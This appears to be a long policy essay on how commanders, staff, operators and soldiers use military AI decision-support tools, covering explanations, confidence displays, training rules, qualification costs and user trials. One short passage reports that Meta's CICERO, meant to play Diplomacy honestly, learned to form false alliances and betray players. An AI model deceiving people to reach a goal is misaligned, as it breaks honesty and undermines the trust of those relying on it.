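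Pfaff accepts that nobody can fully assess fit until after a decision. The scores would therefore need their own track record, showing whether high-scoring plans turn out better.

Pfaff and Wood agree that commanders do not need a complete explanation of how a system works. Commanders already use tools whose inner workings they do not understand, and rely on calibration, procedures and colleagues who challenge the results. But Wood expects familiarity with a system to make people better at spotting problems, while Pfaff warns that people may stop paying attention to a system that is nearly always right. Both effects are plausible, and familiarity is more likely to help if users regularly see the system's mistakes.

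### Do explanations improve decisions?

*Black Box Warfare* comes closest to a real military decision. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features in a replica targeting system made Israeli personnel less averse to the AI's advice and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, the second experiment gave participants three points of source data. If so, the study mainly supports showing people the evidence. It is unclear from the abstract whether participants approved more of the right targets, and people who become less averse to advice may also accept more bad advice.

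Measuring how accurately people use automated advice requires tasks with known answers. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) asked people to choose the best uninhabited vehicle for a series of missions, using automated advice they could accept or reject. Participants used the advice more accurately when the display showed more information about it. Adding the automation's confidence to the display did not improve accuracy.

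A follow-up, *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, reports that the benefit of transparency in the team's earlier studies was 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Its own 73 participants were students, who chose between two vehicles on each of 150 missions. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* reports that people in defence-funded Australian experiments also allocated resources better when an AI planner explained its decisions.

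Several civilian experiments are less encouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw an AI prediction, and then saw an explanation. The prediction improved their accuracy to 48.8%. After the explanation, accuracy stayed the same, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. The published statistics imply a sample of about 27 people, so this small rise in confidence is uncertain.

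*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises a larger experiment from 2021 with over 1,500 participants. Those who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including the wrong ones. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that neither text nor visual explanations significantly improved people's ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice.

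The kind of explanation probably accounts for some of these differences. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions with help from AI, explanations that cited specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching to another answer by 12%. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* cites earlier research suggesting that an explanation's benefit depends largely on whether it lets people verify the output. For example, an officer can check the picture against "The roof object is 6 metres long and has a hook at one end", whereas "The model found features typical of launchers" mostly repeats the label.

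Explanations also take time. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers 20 papers on explanations. In these papers, some explanations increased trust in complex visual tasks, while others increased mental workload or slowed people down. An officer planning a strike for the afternoon can take ten seconds to read an explanation, but a squad leader under fire cannot.

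None of these experiments tested Pfaff's main concern, a system whose reliability changes while people are using it. *From transparency to trust*, a doctoral project at Tilburg University, plans to test whether explanations help military users in that situation or make them rely on the system too much.

### What "70%" means

A model's raw confidence score is its own estimate, which may not match how often its labels are correct. The score is well calibrated if about 70 of every 100 labels marked "70%" are correct. A model may be well calibrated in tests but not elsewhere. For example, only 45 of 100 such labels might be correct over woodland. Technicians can discover this by checking a sample, and the display should then show 45% instead of 70% for woodland pictures.

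People respond to the certainty an AI displays. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 208 people rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. Their average was about 5.88 when the AI displayed high certainty and 5.63 when it displayed low certainty. Whether the advice was correct made less difference, with averages of about 5.82 for correct advice and 5.68 for incorrect advice. Both effects were small, and the type of explanation had no measurable effect on confidence.

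*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in a final decision moves towards the AI's stated confidence. West Point cadets were more likely than the public to look at an AI tool's confidence indicators, according to Defense One (2026), but this helps only if the indicators are accurate.

Combining reports can make a score too high. The sergeant's software raised the score for the vehicle's label from 70% to 90% by adding a radar signal. If there was only an even chance that the signal came from the same vehicle, the score should have been about 80%, halfway between the two. The private's note about a crane should have lowered it further. If the display shows only "90%", the user can't see that the software assumed the signal came from the same vehicle.

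### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model can explain its answers fluently, but it generates an explanation the same way it generates an answer, by predicting which words are likely to come next. The explanation may be sensible and still have little to do with what produced the answer.

Pfaff gives the example of Scale Donovan, a planning program from Scale AI that cannot calculate routes over terrain. If a user asked how long a column would take to cross a valley, the answer would be a guess. The program could output "four hours" and list a steep road and a narrow bridge as reasons, even though it had calculated nothing. A staff officer should ask for the distance, the assumed speed and the map, and check the arithmetic. If the model can run a separate route-planning program, the display should show that program's inputs and result.

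Long explanations may make this worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking closely whether they are accurate or logical. It proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to counter unjustified doubt without encouraging people who already trust the system to rely on it more. To do this, a headquarters would need a reliable way to tell when an officer's doubt is unjustified.

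Some systems may also make false statements because doing so helps them reach a goal. Pfaff cites CICERO, which Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy. Meta intended it to play honestly, but it learned to form false alliances and betray other players. Users of planning software should therefore check the reasons it gives, although this example does not mean that it will deceive them.

### What each user could see about the vehicle

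The squad leader, the fires officer and the theatre commander all need to know how uncertain the report is, where it came from and how old it is, but they need different amounts of detail. The table shows a suggested display for each, as it would appear ten minutes after the drone took its picture.

| | Squad leader | Fires officer | Theatre commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "Launcher or crane?" | 70% from the picture, 90% only if the radar signal matches; private's note reads "maybe crane" | "11 confirmed, 1 doubtful" |
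| Source | "Drone" | Still picture and radar signal, side by side | Number of vehicles that only one sensor has detected |
| Age | "10 min" | Picture 10 minutes old, radar signal 50 minutes old | Date of the oldest sighting in the count |

The squad leader can read this in about two seconds. It leaves out the percentage because staying behind cover is sensible at either 70% or 90%. It keeps the word "crane" so the squad knows what to look for if the vehicle comes into view.

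The fires officer has until 14:00 and needs enough evidence to challenge the label. The simulated system in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* is one model for displaying that evidence. Participants saw its report on whether satellite data contained troops, and could choose to review three pieces of data and a statement of confidence. But users can easily skip an optional review, as the sergeant skipped the private's note. For a proposed strike, the picture and the note should appear beside the approval button without an extra click.

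The theatre commander cannot inspect every vehicle, so they need to know how far to trust the total on the display. Suppose the display counts twelve vehicles and each label has a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twelve labels are right is 28%. The chance that at least ten are right is 89%, so the screen could show "10–12" instead of "12".

Even that range would be too narrow if the labelling errors have a common cause. If the model mistakes every folded crane for a launcher, and the enemy has just moved a repair company north, several of the twelve vehicles could be mislabelled at once, and the arrow for air defences moving north could be showing the movement of tow trucks. To help users judge this risk, the display could show how many of the vehicles used to draw the arrow a person has identified from a clear picture.

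## What training does each kind of user need?

A display that reads "10–12" helps a theatre commander only if the commander knows what could put the true number outside that range. A squad leader who reads "Launcher or crane?" must be able to tell the two apart. Governments have promised such training, but their promises differ in whom they cover and how binding they are.

### Which rules require training?

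AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), a copy of the November 2023 text, asks states to train personnel who "use or approve the use" of military AI. They should understand a system's limits well enough to judge when to use it and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The quoted phrase covers both the general who approves a strike and the sergeant who checks the label. The Biden administration first released the declaration at an international summit in February 2023, according to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026).

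The declaration isn't legally binding, as the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* notes. Another non-binding declaration, from a summit in February 2026, also calls for training, but neither the United States nor China signed it, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires each service to "certify that operators have been trained" to exercise judgement over the use of force and to follow the law of war. The services must also review their training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand how a system behaves in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. The directive requires certification only for operators, and it sets no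 minimum training hours, exam or expiry date.

Before the Pentagon fields certain autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it. The deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent, which is when a service is most likely to cut training short.

The directive covers weapons whose software identifies or ranks targets for an operator, but not systems that aren't weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this excludes software that recommends targets or courses of action to a headquarters. A gunner whose weapon sight draws boxes around vehicles would therefore need certified training, but a sergeant at brigade who merges reports about the same vehicles would not, even though the sergeant's click can bring artillery fire on one of them.

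This may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough time for analysis, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from systems that recommend targets. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. The deadline passed in early September, and the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

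Britain's rule covers more systems but is less strict. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to every defence project that includes AI, whether a planning tool or a drone. Each major defence organisation names a person responsible for ensuring that staff working with AI are suitably qualified and experienced. The document also says training should cover unusual cases that trigger "reversionary ways of working", meaning going back to doing the job without the AI.

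JSP 936 reserves "must" for compulsory requirements, but most of its passage on training users says "should". Its cover note calls it an "aiming point" that some organisations cannot yet meet. The Cove treats this version of JSP 936 and the 2023 American directive as the rules in force, though JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026.

### First aid for everyone, surgery for a few

The Pentagon's 2020 AI education strategy, which came before most of these rules, divided staff into those who lead, drive, create, embed, facilitate and employ AI, and set out what each group should learn. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the office behind the strategy into the office of the chief digital and AI officer.

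*An AI-Ready Military Workforce* (Cruickshank, 2023), published in the National Defense University's journal, reports that the new office was trying out a "Lead AI" course for senior leaders by mid-2023. But the "Embed AI" role, which would cover technicians who keep models working, did not appear to have any training.

Cruickshank, a researcher at West Point, proposes five levels of training and compares them to military medicine. The Army teaches every soldier first aid, gives units medics, staffs aid stations with nurses and physician assistants, and sends the worst cases to surgeons. Similarly, every user of an AI system would learn to notice when it is malfunctioning. Technicians would adjust models and check their data. A smaller group, whom Cruickshank calls functionaries, would have master's degrees and build quick solutions for a particular unit, and a few experts would work only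 on AI. Leaders and the people who buy equipment form a separate level, because they need to know which problems suit AI but do not have to work on the models.

Each higher technical level has fewer people because expertise is expensive and most units seldom need it. Cruickshank therefore wants the military to train many technicians before it tries to train many experts, whose skills would fade from lack of use.

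The comparison with first aid is limited because a soldier can usually see that somebody is bleeding, while a wrong label may look just like a right one. AI systems also fail in different ways, whereas first aid works in much the same way on every patient. Cruickshank illustrates this with Google Maps and the detection model in a camera, and suggests teaching users when their unit receives the equipment. An hour on the faults of one recognition model would probably help the sergeant more than a day on general principles of machine learning.

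Users also cannot always pass a difficult case to someone more expert. A medic can stabilise a casualty and call for a helicopter, but a tank crew cannot send a doubtful label to a technician and wait for an answer. Users who have less time to decide therefore need to learn more beforehand.

### What each user should be able to do

This suggested curriculum is based on the needs and failures described so far. It gives each role something to do in the three situations where being taught which button to press doesn't help.

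| User | Spot a failure | Work without the system | Refuse its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Notice that every option depends on one unchecked label | Decide from a spoken briefing and a paper map | When nobody can date a key fact and there is time to find out |
| Staff officer | Notice reasons without figures, or a blank that the software treated as "yes" | Build a short target list or supply schedule by hand | When the plan conflicts with something a specialist knows |
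| Operator | Notice more errors after an update or a change in the weather | Identify vehicles from pictures with the boxes switched off | When the picture contradicts the label |
| Soldier | Notice that a symbol is old or has stopped moving | Navigate by compass and report by radio | When the screen marks a person as an enemy and the soldier cannot confirm it |
| Technician | Notice that incoming data no longer resemble the training data | Restore an earlier version of the model | When an update fails on known problem cases |

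Commanders' training is the easiest to neglect, because commanders have little time and rarely use the software. But a commander who asks "What does this plan depend on?" can expose a doubtful label that three subordinates have already accepted. An instructor could teach commanders to ask this by presenting several plans, each with one hidden assumption, and allowing only two questions about each.

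Staff officers need to know which tasks a language model is meant for, and they need practice in checking its arithmetic, for example by working out the speed implied by its travel time for a column. CSET warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse. Officers can ask a chatbot about fuel consumption as easily as they can ask it to shorten a report, so a list of permitted tasks may help them more than a lesson on phrasing questions.

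Training can give operators the feedback that ordinary work lacks, because an instructor can use old pictures for which the correct answers are known. The instructor can also choose rare faults and show twenty examples of one in a morning.

The exercise should include many cases in which the model is right and the picture is hard to read. Operators who see only planted errors would learn to reject everything.

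Training for soldiers has to be short and physical. The instructor might switch off the tablets halfway through a night patrol and have the squad finish with a compass and radio. Soldiers should also learn to act more readily on the system's warnings than on the targets it marks. If the screen shows a launcher behind the ridge and nobody can see one, the squad loses little by staying in cover. But a soldier should not fire on a distant figure just because the screen marks it as hostile, if nobody can see a weapon.

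Technicians need the authority to act on what they find. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, JSP 936 requires staff to take it out of use until somebody at the right level has reviewed it. A technician who has never practised this may hesitate to switch off a model that a general is using. The general's staff need to practise it too, because they would have to carry on without the model.

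### What forces provided in 2025 and 2026

Public accounts of actual training describe access and materials more often than hours or standards. According to Terrill, the Marine Corps gave dozens of units access and training when it began its Maven rollout in 2025, and held a training summit in August 2026. After opening the system to all commands that October, it put training materials on a secure website, encouraged each command to name an implementation lead and said it would publish an implementation plan separately. Terrill mentions no minimum training hours and no exam that Marines must pass before receiving an account.

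Online materials suit people who already know what they need to learn. An intelligence analyst, for example, can look up how to filter detections by date. But a supply officer who does not know that an empty field may mean "nobody checked" has no reason to look it up.

British organisations have done more to teach general principles. By October 2025, more than half of the organisations under the UK Ministry of Defence had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The ministry wants its whole workforce to have basic competence in using AI tools, which would include chatbots. It offers central digital courses and a set of playing cards that prompt development teams to discuss ethical problems. A handbook linked to JSP 936 explains the requirements to leaders, developers and users, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

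The "more than half" figure counts organisations, which range from the Army to an agency that runs oil pipelines, so it doesn't show how many soldiers have had any training. People may also learn in an ethics course why they should check a target, but not how to do it on a particular screen.

In the United States, the office that could help with such training is understaffed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October audit by the Government Accountability Office. In 2023, the Pentagon authorised its Responsible AI Division, which helps manage education on the guidelines, to hire ten people. By February 2026 the division had filled three of the posts and was unlikely to fill the rest. It serves a department with more than 300 AI projects.

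The auditors surveyed officials from ten of those projects, too few to represent all 300. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anybody would monitor the systems after deployment. If nobody records the faults that appear after deployment, instructors can teach only those that testers found beforehand.

Mario Roberts, the Army intelligence AI chief, sees the largest skills gap among technicians. He told FedScoop that the Army's workforce did not yet have the skills to run data centres, fine-tune models and deploy them at scale, according to ExecutiveGov. Roberts thinks retraining alone does not make existing staff experts, because expertise takes time to develop. The Army had recently deployed an AI model in a way it later found was wrong for that model.

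Roberts has relied on courses before, sending IT staff to earn certificates in platforms such as Microsoft Azure when the Army had no job specialty for cloud computing. That is consistent with the present warning if a course is only the start of becoming an expert. It also suggests that the Army should keep newly trained technicians in technical jobs long enough to learn from their mistakes. Roberts argues that the Army will learn only by using AI in its units, and does not want to slow deployment until the skills exist. This is a reasonable way to train technicians on software that sorts documents, but a poor one for a system that recommends targets, because the mistakes they learn from would harm people outside the Army.

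The Army is also creating more specialist jobs. Its guidance of October 1, 2026 expands the career fields for unmanned systems and robotics, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and a Senate bill would set up dedicated career fields under a new robotics command. These jobs should help with flying and repairing drones, but they will not necessarily produce the people Roberts lacks, because a good drone mechanic may not know how to fine-tune the model on board.

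A Pentagon memo of September 28, 2026 on counter-drone equipment usefully counts the delivery of a system as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which depends partly on training (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). It also tells officials to grant interim approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. Whether the training requirement slows any delivery will depend on how a unit shows that its operators are ready.

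### Is an operator qualification worth its cost?

Besides exams for operators involved in lethal operations, CSET proposes regular certification for whole units that use decision-support systems. Units would also share performance figures with data scientists and testers, so that the certification reflects how the system is working now.

The total time spent on training depends mostly on who has to qualify. If all of Maven's roughly 80,000 users took a two-day, 16-hour course, it would take 1.28 million hours, about what 710 people work in a year. If only the tenth who handle targets had to take it, the total would fall to about what 71 people work in a year.

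Staff turnover and software updates add training time every year. If those 8,000 people change jobs every two years, 4,000 newcomers need the course each year, which takes 64,000 hours. If the software changes significantly four times a year and everyone in the group spends two hours on each change, that takes another 64,000. The total is less than 1% of the group's working time. These figures leave out instructors, travel and the work of writing exams, but time alone still seems a weak reason to reject qualification for people who handle targets. It is a better reason to exempt an officer who uses Maven only to file a weekly report from qualification.

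If a cell's only qualified operator is absent a fifth of the time, the cell must either stop using the system on those days or let an unqualified person use it. With three qualified operators, all would be absent less than 1% of the time in peacetime. In combat one shell could wound all three, so the rule that only qualified operators may use the system also needs an exception that allows others to use it in an emergency, provided that use is recorded.

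Turnover also limits how much any exam can help. If an operator needs a year to become proficient and moves after two, the unit has a proficient operator half the time. Extending the posting to three years raises this to two-thirds. A longer posting may therefore help more than another exam, though it could slow the careers of the people who accept it.

Updates are frequent, and how much training operators need after each one depends on what changed. When a button moves, a short notice is enough. When a new version of the recognition model confuses different vehicles than the old one did, operators need to see examples and answer questions about them. When the software gains a mode that can act without approval, operators should qualify again before using it. The American directive already requires testers to check changes to a weapon's software for new operating states. Testers could use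 the same tests to decide which of the three responses operators need.

The exam has to measure performance, because crews can complete their training events without reaching the required standard, as they had in a 2006 Patriot test. It also needs enough wrong labels to reveal candidates who sometimes follow them. A candidate who follows one wrong label in five has a 33% chance of catching every error in an exam with five wrong labels, but only about a 1% chance in an exam with twenty. Examiners should also count the correct labels that candidates reject, since otherwise someone could pass by rejecting everything.

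On balance, the case for requiring a qualification is strong for operators and staff officers who handle targets and weak for most other users. Commanders are difficult because they approve the strikes, but few generals will take an exam that a junior instructor could fail them in. Certifying the whole unit avoids this problem, because the commander then has to take part in the exercise, and an assessor can see whether they ask about a planted error.

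### A responsible-AI officer in each unit

CSET compares its proposed responsible-AI officer to the safety officers who already report accidents in the armed services. Besides reporting failures, the officer would pass on new information and help people understand AI. When the technician finds that the model confuses cranes with launchers, the officer could make sure the sergeant hears about it the same day.

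Britain has tried something similar at two levels. The defence ministry lists 17 organisations that have each nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. These officers oversee policy and sign off yearly statements but do not test or run systems. Some of the organisations also have working-level officers who report to the senior one. *Laying the Groundwork* calls them "a model for success".

The report gives no figures on incidents reported or errors prevented, and its description of the officers' duties repeats CSET's proposal almost word for word. It is therefore evidence that the ministry likes the idea and has some early examples, but not that the officers have made any system safer. The report also identifies a shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem in all the organisations' statements, and a new post in every unit would add to the demand for them.

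Making the role a part-time duty would keep the cost down. If one person in each of six battalions spent a day a week on it, the brigade would need the equivalent of 1.2 full-time posts. *Laying the Groundwork* reports that experts who supported the senior officers alongside their main jobs did well on some projects, but that larger organisations need dedicated teams. An officer doing the role part-time might also neglect it during a busy week of operations, when most incidents are likely to occur.

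Independence is at least as important as hours. An officer who reports only to the battalion commander may be reluctant to record that the commander approved a strike based on a bad label, so the officer also needs a way to report outside the battalion. The Marine Corps's implementation leads would be convenient candidates for the job, but their task is to get more people using Maven, which gives them a reason to play down its faults.

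### Which skills fade, and for whom?

Users may forget how to use the system, or they may become worse at doing the job without it. An analyst who works with Maven every day will remember the controls but may get slower at finding vehicles in pictures the system hasn't marked. A reserve officer who opens it once a month may forget the controls.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that people who repeatedly defer to AI recommendations may become less able to make complex assessments themselves, which would also weaken their oversight of the system. The argument is plausible, but they offer no measurements. Cruickshank's warning that experts' skills would fade is also a prediction.

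The closest military evidence comes from Patriot officers, whose skill at tracking aircraft weakened after years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. Both automation and the change in what they practised contributed. Nobody needed the skill until the war, so the case still shows that a force can go years without noticing it has lost one.

These cases do not show how long operators would retain what they learn in a two-day course on an AI system, so yearly certification is a guess at the right interval. A force could retest some operators after three months, others after six and others after twelve, and set the interval by when their scores drop. It should analyse the results of daily and occasional users separately, since an interval based on their combined average would suit neither group.

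Daily users mainly need practice without the system. A targeting cell could work one shift in twenty without its recognition model, and could schedule those shifts during exercises instead of operations. Some soldiers kept whiteboard maps at the July 2026 trial, but they will probably stop once everyone trusts the tablets, unless exercises require the maps.

New users may never have learned to work without the system. An analyst who joined in 2025, for example, may never have built a target list by hand, and a test of skill loss would not detect this because it would show no decline. The first course for such analysts has to include working without the system, before the software makes that seem unnecessary.

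## How can a military find out whether the intended users can use a system?

Retesting shows whether operators have kept their skills. An army also needs to know whether they do the job better with a system than without it, which a model's accuracy score doesn't measure.

### Why a better model can give worse results

Suppose an old recognition model labels 1,000 pictures and gets 850 right. Its users know it often makes mistakes, so they check every label and correct 120 of the 150 errors, which leaves 30. A new model gets 940 right. After a few good weeks, its users stop opening most of the pictures and correct only 12 of the 60 errors, which leaves 48. The model's accuracy has risen from 85% to 94%, but the accuracy of the final labels has fallen from 97% to about 95%.

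To beat the old result, the new model's users would have to catch more than half of its errors. People who check carefully also sometimes overturn correct labels. If the old model's users overturned 18 correct labels, both groups would end up with 48 wrong labels, and the new model's users would finish much sooner. A trial therefore has to record the errors people miss, the correct labels they reject and the time they take.

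Kane and Chaudhry cite 2024 scores of 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts, but these also don't measure how well an analyst does when working with Maven. An analyst who accepted every label from Maven would score 60%. If the analyst and Maven made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 94% of the time, so an analyst who always knew which to believe would score about 94%. The real figure probably lies between the two, depending on the display, the training and the time available.

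### The Pentagon's 2024 framework

In May 2024, the Pentagon's AI office announced that it had published a set of frameworks for testing AI (CDAO, 2024). They cover the model, its connection to other systems, its use in operations, and human-systems integration, meaning how well people and equipment work together.

The human-systems framework covers workload, mental models, trust and task performance. Testers need to measure these separately because a person can like a tool, find it easy to use and still make worse decisions with it. The table suggests how to measure each one and which users it matters most for.

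| Measure | How to test it | Most important for |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Questionnaires, plus a count of what users miss around them | Soldiers and crews doing another job |
| Mental model | Users predict when the system will fail | Operators and technicians |
| Trust | How often users follow right and wrong outputs | Staff officers and commanders |
| Task performance | Correct decisions and time taken, with and without AI | Everyone |

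The mental-model test costs little to run. A tester shows the sergeant at brigade 40 unlabelled pictures and asks which ones the model will get wrong. If the sergeant picks out the ones it does get wrong, such as the folded cranes, the sergeant understands the model well enough to work with it. If the guesses are no better than chance, a high trust rating is a warning that the sergeant trusts the model without knowing when it fails.

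It is unclear how much testers still use the framework. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, has a section on the 2024 frameworks and calls for early testing of calibrated trust and human-machine teaming. The announcement was still online in July 2026. The AI office, CDAO, also offers project teams a list of questions, such as whether they test the whole system as well as its parts and whether they can monitor it continuously. The framework therefore seems to remain available as guidance, but its availability is weak evidence that anyone applies it.

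The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets policy and procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect in December 2024, less than six months before the Pentagon cut the office that issued it.

### What soldier touchpoints reveal

A soldier touchpoint is an event at which US Army troops try a prototype while its designers can still change it. (It is unrelated to interface touch points, where people enter or correct data.) Some touchpoints take a few hours, while the largest efforts run for years and involve hundreds of soldiers, according to The Company Leader's *Soldier Centered Design* (2024). The Army's simulation and training office uses focus groups, surveys and observation, and lets soldiers talk directly to the contractors, according to *Soldier Touch Points Play Critical Role in PEO STRI Priorities* from DVIDS, the US military's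 media service.

In February 2026, 13 soldiers spent five days at Fort Belvoir in Virginia with early designs for FALCONS, a long-range sensor for scouts and artillery observers that will use AI to help detect and recognise targets. Engineering psychologists watched the soldiers handle the equipment and recorded their comments on its shape, buttons and screens, according to DVIDS's *Soldiers Engage with Advanced Battlefield Sensor Prototypes*. A session like this can reveal an oversized grip or a confusing menu while it is still cheap to fix. This one was not designed to measure whether the AI helps a scout recognise a vehicle.

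A test with few participants will probably reveal common problems but can easily miss rarer ones. With 13 participants, a problem that affects one user in five has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once, while a problem that affects one in 20 has only a 49% chance. In a force of 10,000 users, that rarer problem would affect 500 people.

The choice of participants matters as much as their number. The FALCONS organisers concluded that future sessions need fire support specialists and cavalry scouts, whose feedback on the screens and operation they considered essential. At a touchpoint for BATDOK-J, software for combat medics, medics used it in realistic scenarios, according to DVIDS's *Inside BATDOK-J's Soldier touchpoint*. If a unit instead sends its keenest gadget users, the designers may not find out which screens other soldiers can't use.

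Coaching users can also make a system look better than it is. In one trial of a virtual trainer, the simulation office explained the trainer's capabilities and limits to users before asking for their opinions. This is sensible when designers want useful comments. But if a trial is meant to predict performance in the field, participants should get only the briefing that ordinary users will get, with no engineer on hand to explain unfamiliar symbols.

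Some programmes test a system with soldiers repeatedly as they develop it. The Army Research Laboratory has spent more than four years developing COA-GPT, an experimental program that drafts courses of action, and has run regular experiments with soldiers during that time. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (DVIDS) reports that COA-GPT could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but it does not compare plans staffs made with and without the program. Repeated sessions can greatly improve a design without showing whether it helps staffs make better plans.

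A touchpoint also doesn't help if nobody acts on a bad result. General John Murray, who then led the Army's modernisation command, gave the IVAS headset as an example of technology that touchpoints improve. The U.S. Army's *Soldier feedback driving Army modernization* quotes him as saying, "If something fails -- it fails early and we learn from it." Soldiers disliked the headset early on, but the Army still bought nearly 10,000. Before each trial, a programme should write down which results would stop the purchase.

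### How to run a sound trial

American law already contains a good standard. As Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, notes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, the law requires field tests under realistic combat conditions to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users".

Typical users of the system that reported the vehicle in the wood range from the privates who fly the drone to the technicians who update the model. Testers should choose participants at random from the units that will receive the system, including people who will use it only once a month.

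Testers should try each role alone and then run the whole chain, because tests of individual users would not show whether they rely on each other's checks. Suppose three people check each label in turn, and each catches 70% of errors. If they check independently, 2.7% of errors get through. If the second and third assume the first has already checked and don't check again, 30% get through.

In a trial, the private should wear gloves and fly on a low battery, and the sergeant should have thirty other reports waiting. Links should fail at awkward moments. The data should come from terrain and seasons that the model's developers did not choose, and should have the gaps and outdated entries found in real databases, such as missing pilot qualifications and buildings whose use has changed. No trial can reproduce the fear of being shot at, so users will probably perform somewhat better in the trial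 than in combat.

Testers need to know the right answers and plant some errors, such as a lookalike, an old record or a launcher that the software fails to mark. They should do this only in exercises, where nobody can fire on a false target.

Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because people who see a mistake every few minutes stay alert. Rare errors require a larger trial. If a model is wrong once in 50 labels and each operator handles 200, each sees four wrong labels, so five operators see 20. If they follow four of those, the true rate of following wrong labels could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. If 40 operators follow 32 of 160 wrong labels, the range narrows to about 15% to 27%. The real range is a little wider, because some operators make many more mistakes than others.

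The same people should do similar tasks with and without the AI system. Half should start with it and half without, to avoid the practice effect that may have improved the results for the tools in DASH 1. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked companies in March 2026 for a test system that compares people alone, AI alone and both together.

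If people alone do as well in a test as people with AI, the software may not be worth the extra weight and training time. If the AI alone does better than people using it, the users are overruling good advice, and the designers need to find out why before anyone considers removing the person. The person may also be there to judge something the test did not score, such as whether a strike is lawful.

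In *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue that testing should involve users throughout a system's life, including after deployment. They think older human-factors methods need adapting for this. If a military doesn't repeat its tests after updates, it might not notice that an update has improved the model but made its users careless, as in the first example in this section.

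A full trial after every update would be slow, and many updates need only a shorter check. A full trial in which 40 people spend two days would take 80 person-days. A shorter check, in which 12 operators spend half a day on known problem cases, would take six. One full trial and three shorter checks a year would therefore take 98 person-days, plus the testers' own time. An update that adds a new mode or a new kind of advice should get a full trial.

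### Can the Pentagon evaluate what it deploys?

Trials like these need testers, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at DOT&E, the operational test office whose reports documented soldiers' dislike of IVAS. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173.

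Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*. In his order to cut the testing office, he predicted savings of more than $300 million a year. But by May 2026 the office had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the changes had affected its testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

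GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in unfamiliar fields, and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults had grown. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

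Faster routes for buying equipment add to the problem. As of February 2026, the test office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts in the "middle tier", a pathway for rapid prototyping and fielding. Its staff feared that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational tests. The lawmakers also complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31. If the reports stay offline, the public will find it harder to learn when another system has problems like those of IVAS.

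The AI office has its own shortages, including the seven vacancies in its Responsible AI Division. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. A council meant to help different parts of the department solve such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Meanwhile, the department reported 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

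Kane and Chaudhry conclude that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale the department needs, and point out that it relies on benchmarks from the companies selling the models. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to assign responsibility for AI oversight, but by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. Kane and Chaudhry want independent centres to test each new version against human analysts and to measure how carefully operators check its output when working at wartime speed.

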